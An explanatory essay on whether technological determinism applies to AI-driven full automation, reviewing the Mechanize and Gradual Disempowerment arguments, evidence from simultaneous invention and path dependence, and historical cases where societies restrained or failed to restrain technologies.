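# Technological determinism and the fate of humans in an economy fully automated by AI

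## What does the argument claim?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course people do not choose, and that this course shapes society. Several writers have recently applied it to the question of what would happen to people if artificial intelligence (AI) could do all paid work. They argue that economic and military competition will decide the outcome, and that the intentions of those who build, buy or regulate AI will have little effect. Some of them expect wealth for nearly everyone, while others expect people to lose their influence over society and perhaps, eventually, the means to live. Critics reply that people can still influence the course AI takes.

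Full automation means that AI and robots can do every task people are now paid to do, and can do it at lower cost. The cost condition is necessary because employers would not replace nurses with robots that cost ten times as much. Under full automation, employers would no longer need human workers, but some people could still have jobs because customers like a human violinist, for example, or the law requires a human judge.

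Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users want. Civilisational competence is how well today's developers, firms and governments can align AI and govern its use. The question about the fate of humans takes that competence as given, along with the world's present rivalries and regulators.

### Two claims under one name

People who speak of technological determinism often conflate two claims. The first is that technology follows its own course, so that roughly the same devices appear in roughly the same order whoever is in charge. The second is that the technology people use shapes their politics, their families and the distribution of power among them. Neither claim implies the other. A historian might think that engineers could easily have settled on something other than the petrol car, and still think that the car remade the American city once it became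 dominant.

*Water Above the Ocean*, Keller's reply to the best-known determinist essay on AI, illustrates the claim about society with crops. Rice needs irrigation, which a group larger than a family has to fund and control, and neighbours must agree on when to drain their fields, whereas wheat suits the family farm. Keller cites studies, some quasi-experimental, which find that the choice of crop affects the kind of society that develops around it, and thinks the difference between plough and hoe farming is even greater. Physical strength matters little in hoe farming, so women do more of the economically valuable work and the society is less patriarchal. The founders of a rice-growing village need not have intended any of these social effects. The example does not bear on invention, because it leaves open whether humanity was bound to take up rice at all.

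Both claims come in a strong form, in which nothing besides technology matters much, and a weak form, in which other causes count too. Few scholars defend the strong form, and for decades few would accept the label "determinist". Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that his department at Cornell had treated determinism as a straw man, a label that critics used and nobody serious adopted.

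Dafoe thinks the term "technological determinism" covers several different ideas. The easiest to accept is technological politics, in which people pursue political ends by building things. His example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. This idea leaves room for choice, at least for whoever commissions the boulevards. Technological momentum is the inertia of a system already in place. A country that has spread its cities out for the car cannot cheaply make them dense, so its early choices are much freer than its later ones. Dafoe takes a third idea, unintended consequences, from the political theorist Langdon Winner. On this view, neither structure nor choice governs history, and societies go from one surprise to the next.

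The strongest kind of determinism in Dafoe's list concerns patterns over long periods, such as the growth in civilisations' energy use, or how Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths soon after 1945. He explains such patterns by military and economic competition, which pushes every group to adopt whatever works. He also thinks the scale of a study tends to determine its conclusion. Researchers who follow a single invention through letters and meetings find people making choices, while those who compare centuries find regularities that nobody chose. Dafoe imagines scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves, and who laugh at a colleague for claiming that the moon moves the sea, although the colleague is right about the tides and only lacks a mechanism to explain them. The argument about AI is made at this larger scale of whole economies over years or decades,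 so one laboratory's decision to delay one product neither confirms nor refutes it.

Technological determinism goes back at least to Karl Marx, who paired the hand-mill with the feudal lord and the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist. UMSL's lecture notes, *Technological Determinism*, present this passage as the hard version of the doctrine. In his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?", the economist Robert Heilbroner gave a qualified yes, arguing that machines change the material conditions in which people live, above all in an age that has released technical change before building the means to guide it. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine" and Jacques Ellul of "la technique" as powers that people end up serving. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) treated determinism, drift and the technological imperative separately. Later, social constructivists, who were sociologists and historians,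 looked for the Machine in workshops and archives and found only people with interests and ideologies, arguing over designs such as the bicycle's. According to Dafoe, determinists and constructivists rarely debated each other directly; they had different tools and asked different questions.

### The four steps

Applied to AI, determinism becomes a chain of four steps. The chain is a composite, since different writers supply different links.

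1. Someone will build AI capable of full automation, whatever anyone else chooses.
2. Whoever declines to use it falls behind, so firms and countries everywhere adopt it.
3. Competition among them then decides what the economy does.
4. Incentives, and not anyone's intent, therefore settle what happens to humans.

Steps 1 and 2 apply the claim about invention and extend it to adoption. Steps 3 and 4 apply a strong form of the claim about society. A reader can accept the steps up to any point and reject the rest. For example, even if every country adopts the technology, a government might tax the proceeds and share them out, in which case step 3 would be false or at least much too simple. If every step is true, incentives will settle the fate of humans, but predicting that fate requires a further claim about what incentives would favour once nobody needs human work. The two best-known statements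 of the argument disagree about what incentives would favour.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. They write that people, who like to think of themselves as the captain of a ship, can at most delay the stream with barriers. For step 1 they rely on the history of invention, in which separate inventors have often reached the same device at nearly the same time. For step 2 they argue that AI could raise productivity in almost every activity, so a nation that refused it would soon be far behind. They also reject the hope that AI might stop at helping workers. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

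Their determinism allows that governments can delay or regulate a technology that brings large and quick advantages, but not that they can forgo it. They expect full automation to bring abundance and longer lives, and conclude that people should hasten it. They give little support for the move from step 3 to step 4. They hold that economic incentives fix the course of civilisation, and they list the benefits that full automation could bring, but they do not show that those incentives would deliver the benefits to people who no longer earn anything.

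Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. In April 2025 they launched a company to produce the training data and simulated workplaces that would enable "the full automation of the economy" (*Announcing Mechanize Inc*, 2025). They measured the market by the wages workers now receive, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, and wrote that they wanted to realise the potential "as soon as possible".

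Mechanize says on its website that it builds environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. Each environment simulates office work and gives a model a task, such as debugging an application. The model's grade on the task is the reward signal in training. The company does not train models itself. It currently focuses on software engineering, and its stated long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy. Its investors include Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Fortune reported that social media users ridiculed the launch and questioned the integrity of Epoch AI, the research organisation that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022.

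The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A firm that sells the means of automation gains if recruits and customers believe that nobody can stop automation. This doesn't refute the essay, but it is a reason to check its premises carefully.

The pessimists published first. In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well in large part because they needed people. Voters and consumers steer these systems deliberately, but the systems also depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the dependence has done much of the steering unnoticed. Remove it, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want. (Kulveit and colleagues call this a loss of "alignment", a wider use of the word, which they apply to societies as well as to AI systems.)

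Humans could be disempowered without any AI seizing power or any sudden leap in AI ability. Firms that hand their decisions to AI outcompete firms that insist on close human oversight, and similar pressures act on governments and culture. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs, even in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because supplying people is no longer profitable.

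Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly for steps 2 to 4. They largely assume step 1 and trace what would follow if AI kept improving. Their conclusion is weaker than strict determinism, since they say that disempowerment could happen and propose ways to slow or avert it. But they also write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The optimists at Mechanize and these pessimists both expect those who hold back to lose to competitors. They disagree chiefly about what an economy would do for people it no longer needed.

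Keller's reply to Mechanize is more useful than a plain rebuttal because it falls between the camps. Keller is a self-described technodeterminist and fears full automation for that reason. Governments of countries with abundant natural resources tend to focus on controlling those resources and neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that did not depend on its citizens' work would be in much the same position, and its citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power they had without labor to withhold. Keller thinks neither is likely to protect them, so this version of step 4 lacks the original's optimism.

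Yet Keller rejects the fatalism of the stream metaphor. Not all water is in the sea; some lies in mountain lakes, and some has stayed frozen in glaciers for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish have kept their way of life despite the incentives of modern America. Keller concedes that in a feudal age a stronger neighbour would have conquered so inefficient a society, so the example shows little more than what tolerant neighbours permit. Keller's better point is that outcomes can depend on early and possibly accidental choices, which is known as path dependence. Britain was going to lose its empire, Keller argues, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while in India the end of British rule displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands, and the resulting countries still differ. One can therefore accept steps 1 and 2 entirely and still hold that the route to full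 automation matters.

Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Arvind Narayanan challenge the argument more directly in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They find an "implicit technological determinism" in the dominant Silicon Valley programme, the assumption that AI has an inner logic which favours automation. They hold that AI could develop in several directions, including close collaboration between people and machines, and that attempts to automate all human labour are unpromising on technical and economic grounds. If so, step 1 is doubtful, because what gets built would depend on what researchers decide to attempt. They trace the present bias partly to the intellectual culture of computer science, which universities could change. But they also trace it partly to economic incentives, and a determinist could restart the argument from little more than that concession.

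### Why present competence matters

Steps 2 and 3 describe rivals who cannot trust one another to hold back. If governments could agree on limits to AI and verify that everyone kept them, nobody would lose a market or a war by holding back, and the pressure to adopt AI would ease. Better alignment would also help, by making AI systems more faithful to the people who run them. But it would not be enough by itself, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, because an AI that does exactly what a hard-pressed firm wants will do whatever the firm must do to compete. Civilisational competence therefore includes governing AI as well as aligning it.

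Writers on both sides of the inevitability question rate that competence low. Kulveit and colleagues observe that employers of people must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while users of AI systems face few equivalent rules or costs. Keller writes that nobody trying to make the transition go well thinks the world is really ready. These are judgements from 2025, not measurements, and competence can improve. Heilbroner's condition also applies: if technology's influence is strongest where the means of guiding it are weakest, the same four steps could hold for one generation and fail for the next.

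## Is the course of technology fixed in advance?

Barnett and colleagues base step 1 of the determinist argument, that someone will build AI capable of full automation, on a general view of invention. They argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding, and that these dependencies form a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. They conclude that people have little say in which technologies appear, in what order or in what form. The historical evidence is good for the claim about which technologies appear, but much weaker for the claims about order and form.

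### Simultaneous invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. They dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passed an electric current through it, a process the industry still uses. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice of an unfinished invention) for an almost identical design.

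Sociologists call such cases multiples. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, quotes his hypothesis from two years earlier that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that appear to have had a single discoverer. Merton reasoned that scientists hurry to publish because they expect someone else to make the same discovery. On this view, apparent single discoveries are, in the words of the historian John Hedley Brooke, "merely forestalled multiples".

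The hypothesis is hard to test because once a discovery is public, nobody has a reason to make it again. Henry Cavendish's work is one of the few cases that allow a test, because many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death and other scientists made them again.

A list of multiples also does not show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that count the duplicates in a whole population of ideas. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a project's life. Hill and Stein found two or more teams working on 2.9% of proteins in structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in one database before publication. The figure for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office decided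 1,329 disputes over who invented something first, against some 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02%.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly how likely an idea is to go unpublished if its inventor gives up. If someone else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing the idea in any year, the chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is between 54 and 67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, that falls to 12%. The calculation assumes the yearly chance is constant, which may well be wrong, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the number of people looking for the idea.

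Important ideas attract more independent efforts. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and found parallel efforts for 105 of them, or 55%. In 72 cases, more than one effort succeeded or came close. The other cases include failed attempts and written descriptions of a device that could plausibly have worked. Potter had to use a good deal of judgement to decide which efforts were independent, but the gap between his 55% and Clancy's 2 or 3% is too wide for that to explain. Both writers attribute the gap mainly to the greater importance of the inventions Potter studied. Clancy concludes that the main lines of technical knowledge are robust but the smaller offshoots are not.

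Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reach a similar view of breakthroughs from citation records. They selected 12,564 heavily cited papers that had displaced the work they built on, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They grouped the papers that had displaced the same predecessor and found that breakthroughs came in clusters. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without being independent discoveries, so the method is a better measure of crowding around a problem than of simultaneous discovery.

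Barnett and colleagues also claim that inventions come quickly once they are possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Potter studied such delays more widely in an essay excerpted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. He asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each major invention first became feasible. More than half of the 166 inventions it could date appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward, and the gaps shrank after 1900. By these estimates, GPT-4's two-year gap was not unusual, though Potter warns that they are an AI's best guesses.

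The GPT-4 case is weaker evidence than it appears, however, because it measures the delay only from when the chips were already available. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, points to earlier decisions. Google published the design of the transformer (the type of neural network behind GPT-4) when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at its start. Drago thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. His figure is a guess, but a short delay after the last prerequisite is no evidence of when the prerequisites had to arrive.

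### What the multiples leave open

All these counts cover only things that somebody invented, so they leave out useful devices that nobody has thought of and goals that many teams have pursued and missed. Physicists in several countries have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, and no one yet sells electricity from it. The safety pin and the pattern-tracing lathe, both discussed in Potter's delay essay, seem to have been feasible and useful long before anyone made them. We can only know of such delays once they end, so the counts miss any that are still going on.

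Even when two inventors make the same invention at about the same time, its design may not be fixed. Hall and Héroult settled on the same details because chemistry offered few ways to do the job, but a steam engine could be built in more than one way. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011), which generally argues strongly that several people tend to arrive at the same invention independently, recounts how James Watt's broad patents drove rivals to develop other kinds of engine to avoid infringing them. One of these, the high-pressure engine, made steam power practical. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached equivalent results about the limits of calculation, Church with a system of symbolic functions and Turing with an imaginary machine. Li and colleagues remark that science would have advanced just as well if Church's version had become the standard.

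The order of discovery can vary too. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides largely stopped reading each other's journals. Clancy cites work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger showing that the subjects of their papers then grew less similar each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. The two groups had the same prerequisites and similar talent, but even over decades they did not make the same discoveries.

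Simultaneous invention also doesn't determine who owns the result. The patent office recorded Bell's telephone application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. According to Lemley, Bell had not yet made his telephone work when he filed. The world would have had telephones either way, but the timing helped decide who controlled them. A similar accident in AI could matter a great deal to people who live on what its owners share.

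This evidence suggests that if one laboratory gave up on building AI that can do all paid work, another would very probably carry on. Invention has the most redundancy when everyone can see that the result would be valuable and many well-funded groups are pursuing it, as is the case here. But the redundancy comes partly from Merton's second condition, the attention of many investigators, which depends on money, law and fashion. The inference also depends on such AI being feasible, which history cannot establish.

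### Convergence and its exceptions

Inventors who read the same journals share ideas as well as the laws of nature, so a better test would compare societies that had no contact. Barnett and colleagues offer such a comparison. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated and terraced their land, laid out cities in grids around plazas, wove dyed cotton, used currency and built in monumental stone. Both had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and professional soldiers.

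This is stronger evidence than the telephone, because neither society could have copied the other. But it covers very few cases. Spain had borrowed much of what is on the list from elsewhere in the Old World (its zero came from India by way of Arabic mathematics), so the comparison is between two hemispheres. The descriptions are also broad. "Monumental stone architecture", for example, covers both a pyramid and a cathedral. A more detailed description would show that only the Spanish had steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, differences that decided the war between the two societies. Both societies did converge on farming, cities and rulers, which is roughly what one would expect if large populations face similar problems, but this doesn't show that such problems usually have only one efficient solution.

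Drago's best-known counterexample is the wheel. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of which ran for more than sixty miles. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on their backs. The llamas are irrelevant, because they lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the people with the wheeled toys. It is fair to ask why people did not use wheelbarrows. Crawford (2022) observes that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility, and a porter may have done the job about as well on steep or broken ground. In that case the wheel fits the determinist account, since the incentive was missing. The example does refute the idea that invention leads automatically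 to use.

Drago's next case is a geared device that Greeks used in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody built anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. This is evidence against any claim that technologies appear promptly and then stay. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they appear eventually, though a delay of some 1,500 years matters to the people who live during it.

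Roman concrete is the weakest of the three examples. Drago considers it the most resilient concrete anyone has made, and builders lost the recipe for nearly two millennia. But he grants that construction today is far superior, so people met the need in other ways. Such losses are compatible with determinism about what technologies do, though not about how they are designed.

He writes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them. This example also weakens his argument, because the mechanism is very close to the one determinists propose.

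Drago's more serious objection is that no evidence could count against the thesis. If a technology comes late or nobody uses it, the determinist can reply that it offered no decisive advantage, or that we have not waited long enough. Merton's argument about forestalled singletons has the same defect. The objection is fair against the claim that a technology will arrive eventually. It has less force against Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. But that holds only if someone judges the advantages before seeing the outcome. Whether societies have ever given up such a technology is a separate historical question. A testable version for AI would specify in advance a capability, a date, and what would count as failure.

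### How small beginnings can decide

If more than one design is sometimes possible, the one that prevails may not prevail on merit. The economic historian Paul David argued this in 1985 using the QWERTY keyboard. Early typewriter makers arranged the keys partly to stop the type bars jamming. Typists then learned that layout, offices bought the machines their typists knew, and new typists learned what the offices had. The layout survived long after the type bars were gone. The economist Brian Arthur gave the general theory in a 1989 article on competing technologies. Many products become more attractive as more people adopt them, because makers learn to produce them cheaply and other firms build things that work with them. Small early events can therefore determine which product comes to dominate a market.

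For example, suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. The first ball is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. The probability of two reds in two draws is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the probability of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

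The pattern continues for any number of draws. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences. The product of the two is 1/(n+1), so after a hundred draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the proportion of red less, and the proportion settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. With coin tosses it would always approach one half. Someone who saw a single urn settle at 90% red might look for whatever made red superior, even though the result came from chance.

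Now suppose red is better, so that each red ball is twice as likely to be drawn as each blue one. The proportion of red then approaches 100% with certainty, whatever happened in the early draws. The number of blue balls grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of reds, so an urn with a million reds would typically hold about a thousand blues. If the advantage is only 10%, the proportion of red still approaches 100%, but so slowly that blue balls could easily make up a fifth of the urn when it holds a million reds.

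In real markets, a worse design can stay dominant permanently if it has a large enough head start. Suppose buyers value a design at its own merit plus one point for every hundred people who already use it. Design A has a merit of 10 and design B a merit of 12. If they start together, everyone buys B. If A has 500 users before B appears, A is worth 15 to the next buyer and B only 12, so buyers keep choosing A. But if B's merit were 30, they would choose B despite A's head start. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a similar point in 1990 when they criticized David's keyboard example. They argued that there was little good evidence that the Dvorak layout, QWERTY's best-known rival, was superior, so the market may not have been stuck with anything much worse.

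### AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them

The most important design choice in AI may be whether to build systems that do a job alone or systems that help a person do it. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist people in the short run, because its abilities are limited. In the long run, they expect systems that replace people to far outcompete systems that assist them.

Their comparison between a cleaner with a vacuum and a thousand cleaning robots assumes that the robots are cheap and can finish the job. If a robot can handle only 95 of every 100 rooms and a person has to clean the other five, the supply of people still limits the number of clean rooms, though the limit is much higher. Once both assumptions hold for every task, the economy is fully automated by definition, and tools that assist workers can survive only where people prefer a human or the law requires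 one. The choice between assisting workers and replacing them is therefore open mainly before full automation, or if the last few tasks prove very hard to automate.

Drago thinks that tools that assist people could stay competitive for a long time. When he wrote in 2025, they were already useful, while autonomous agents were still unreliable. Individuals who want help also far outnumber firms that want to automate, and they try new products faster, so makers of assisting tools could learn and improve sooner. He compares this to solar power, which became cheap because it was produced in quantity. Drago has a commercial stake in this view, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds AI that belongs to a single user.

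This argument follows the urn model and has the same weakness. Products that assist people and products that replace them do not compete like red and blue balls, because the same models often power both, and each improvement that makes an assistant more capable also brings it closer to working without a person. Having many customers also does not help if they are poor. Drago concedes this and concludes that the market for assistance is strongest while ordinary people still earn. If many of them lose their jobs first, assistive tools could become a feasible technology that nobody can afford to develop. Path dependence is therefore a reason to act early, though acting early may not be enough.

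Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, described a similar danger in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap". When machines imitate people, workers become easier to replace and lose the bargaining power they would need to demand a different kind of machine. Workers remain necessary if machines instead extend what people can do, so they can insist on a share of the gains. He believes engineers, managers and governments all put too much emphasis on imitation. The United States, for example, taxes wages more heavily than capital, which rewards a firm for replacing an employee even when the machine is no better.

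In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use history to argue that innovation follows the vision and interests of powerful people, and that its direction has changed when others gained power. They want to use taxes, research funding and organised labour to favour machines that make workers more useful. If Brynjolfsson is right about the tax code, part of the present bias towards automation comes from policy rather than the technology itself. Policy can influence the choice between two designs of similar merit. If replacing workers became several times cheaper, policy would have to do far more, and in many countries at once.

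In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better, apparently because people do not know when to overrule it. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions. The experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, so they used systems much weaker than today's, and many of them gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI.

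IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had machines to help them. For some years a person and a program together could beat a program alone. Then the programs improved until the person had almost nothing to add. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people may remain useful for longer in work where someone has to decide what counts as a good result. But the history of chess suggests that a person and a machine together do better at a task than the machine alone only while the person has knowledge that the machine lacks.

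## Have societies given up technologies that offered an advantage?

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have stopped some technologies. Regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. They explain these cases by arguing that people can forgo a technology if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, or if the technology's benefits take decades to arrive. They think people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, as they expect full automation to do.

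### The cases behind the rule

Nuclear power fits the rule, since a country without reactors can burn coal or gas. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, estimates that giving up nuclear power still cost some countries tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths. It also attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. When opposition and regulation slowed construction, builders learned less and reactors stayed expensive, so the alternatives look better today partly because people chose them earlier.

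Barnett and colleagues contrast this with nuclear weapons, which no conventional explosive can replace and which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They also cite the printing press. Catholic monarchs of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to limit it through licences and censorship, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. The example is weak support for the rule, because the monarchs used presses themselves and objected only to some of what other people printed.

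The British ban on exporting machinery is a better example. From the 1770s Parliament forbade the export of textile machines and the tools for making them. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and took them to the United States. By the end of 1790 he was running a spinning mill in Rhode Island, nineteen years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered mill in Derbyshire. Parliament did not repeal the last of the ban until 1843.

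In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have scrambled telephone calls but let the government recover the keys. Phil Zimmermann had already released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and users soon copied it around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charging him. The government abandoned the chip, and by 2000 it had lifted most of its export controls. Encryption spread faster than spinning mills because anyone could copy the software at almost no cost. A finished AI model is also a file that can be copied.

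Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage. A clone of a brilliant physicist would need twenty years or more to grow up, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. Much the same applies to germline editing, which makes inheritable changes to the genes of embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on the matter prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead, so they lose little under the bans.

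### Cases that strain the rule

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and policy, gathers evidence that societies have given up advantageous technologies. His examples include weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft, and elsewhere he has counted about 160 candidate cases, though many still need analysis. He argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the projects they abandoned. But he also finds that states often dropped a project because it looked unworkable or too expensive, or because officials were fighting each other, so those cases don't show restraint. Some of his explanations are also doubtful. He attributes the early decline of the electric car to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time gave drivers a good practical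 reason to prefer petrol.

His most important evidence concerns nuclear weapons. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

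The remaining warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026. Many of the countries that chose not to have nuclear weapons also received something in exchange, such as American protection. Inspectors could check on them because making bomb fuel requires large plants that are easy to spot. So the history of nuclear weapons supports step 1 of the determinist argument, that someone will build the technology, but is evidence against step 2, that everyone will then adopt it.

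The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when scientists began to defect in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Yet most other members seem to have kept to the convention, and the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, suffered no obvious military loss. The Soviet Union gained little by cheating, because biological weapons act slowly and are hard to aim, and both superpowers already had nuclear weapons.

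Critics of determinism also cite silk, whose production China kept secret from the West for centuries after the Silk Road opened around 100 BC. According to the Byzantine historian Procopius, monks smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople in about 550 AD, and the Byzantines then guarded the secret too. China was protecting an advantage, not giving one up, but the example suggests that a monopolist can hold back the spread of a valuable technology for a very long time if the technology depends on something outsiders cannot easily obtain.

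Maas also mentions a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603. Noel Perrin popularised this story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), but historians of Japan have largely rejected it. The shoguns regulated gunsmiths and gun ownership, but regional lords kept their arsenals. The historian David Howell showed in 2009 that many farmers owned guns, mainly to drive animals off their crops. As a determinist would expect, gun design stagnated while Japan was at peace and had little contact with foreign armies, and the country rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

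Policy can help create substitutes, though Barnett and colleagues write as if substitutes either exist or do not. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer. For many uses, industry had no replacement ready. DuPont, the largest producer, had said a year earlier that it could develop some in about five years if regulation assured it of a market. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and rich members later paid poor ones to switch. In 2018 scientists detected unexpected emissions of one CFC. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

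Drago makes a similar argument about renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete on price. He calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. (He says renewables produce close to half of electricity, but they produce about a third, and his figure is nearer to their share of capacity.) The subsidies changed what people build, but they have not made anyone give up fossil fuels, and world coal use reached a new record in 2024.

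Geoengineering fits neither of the rule's exemptions well. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet within months or years, faster than any other method. AI Impacts estimates the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. Yet scientists and campaigners have stopped even small experiments. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases like this, in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that using such trials for covid vaccines would have saved at least 100,000 lives. The boards that approve medical research are blamed if a volunteer dies but get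 little credit if a vaccine arrives early.

In both cases, most of the benefit would have gone to the public. A country that cooled the planet would also have cooled it for its rivals, and a drug company could not have captured the value of the lives it saved. AI Impacts' main reason for doubting that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the gains.

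| Technology | Gain to a defector | How fast it came | Could others see cheating? | Substitutes | Outcome | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk | Large | Years | Poorly | Other cloth | Secret eventually leaked | About 650 years in the West |
| Printing press | Large | Months | Partly | Handwritten copies | Censorship failed | Little |
| Textile machinery | Large | Years | Poorly | Hand spinning | Designs leaked | About 20 years |
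| Strong encryption | Moderate | At once | No | Weak encryption | Controls collapsed | Under 10 years |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | About a decade | Yes | Coal, gas, later renewables | Some countries refuse it | Decades in those countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | At once, when built | Mostly | Protection by an ally | Nine states have them | Decades for many capable states |
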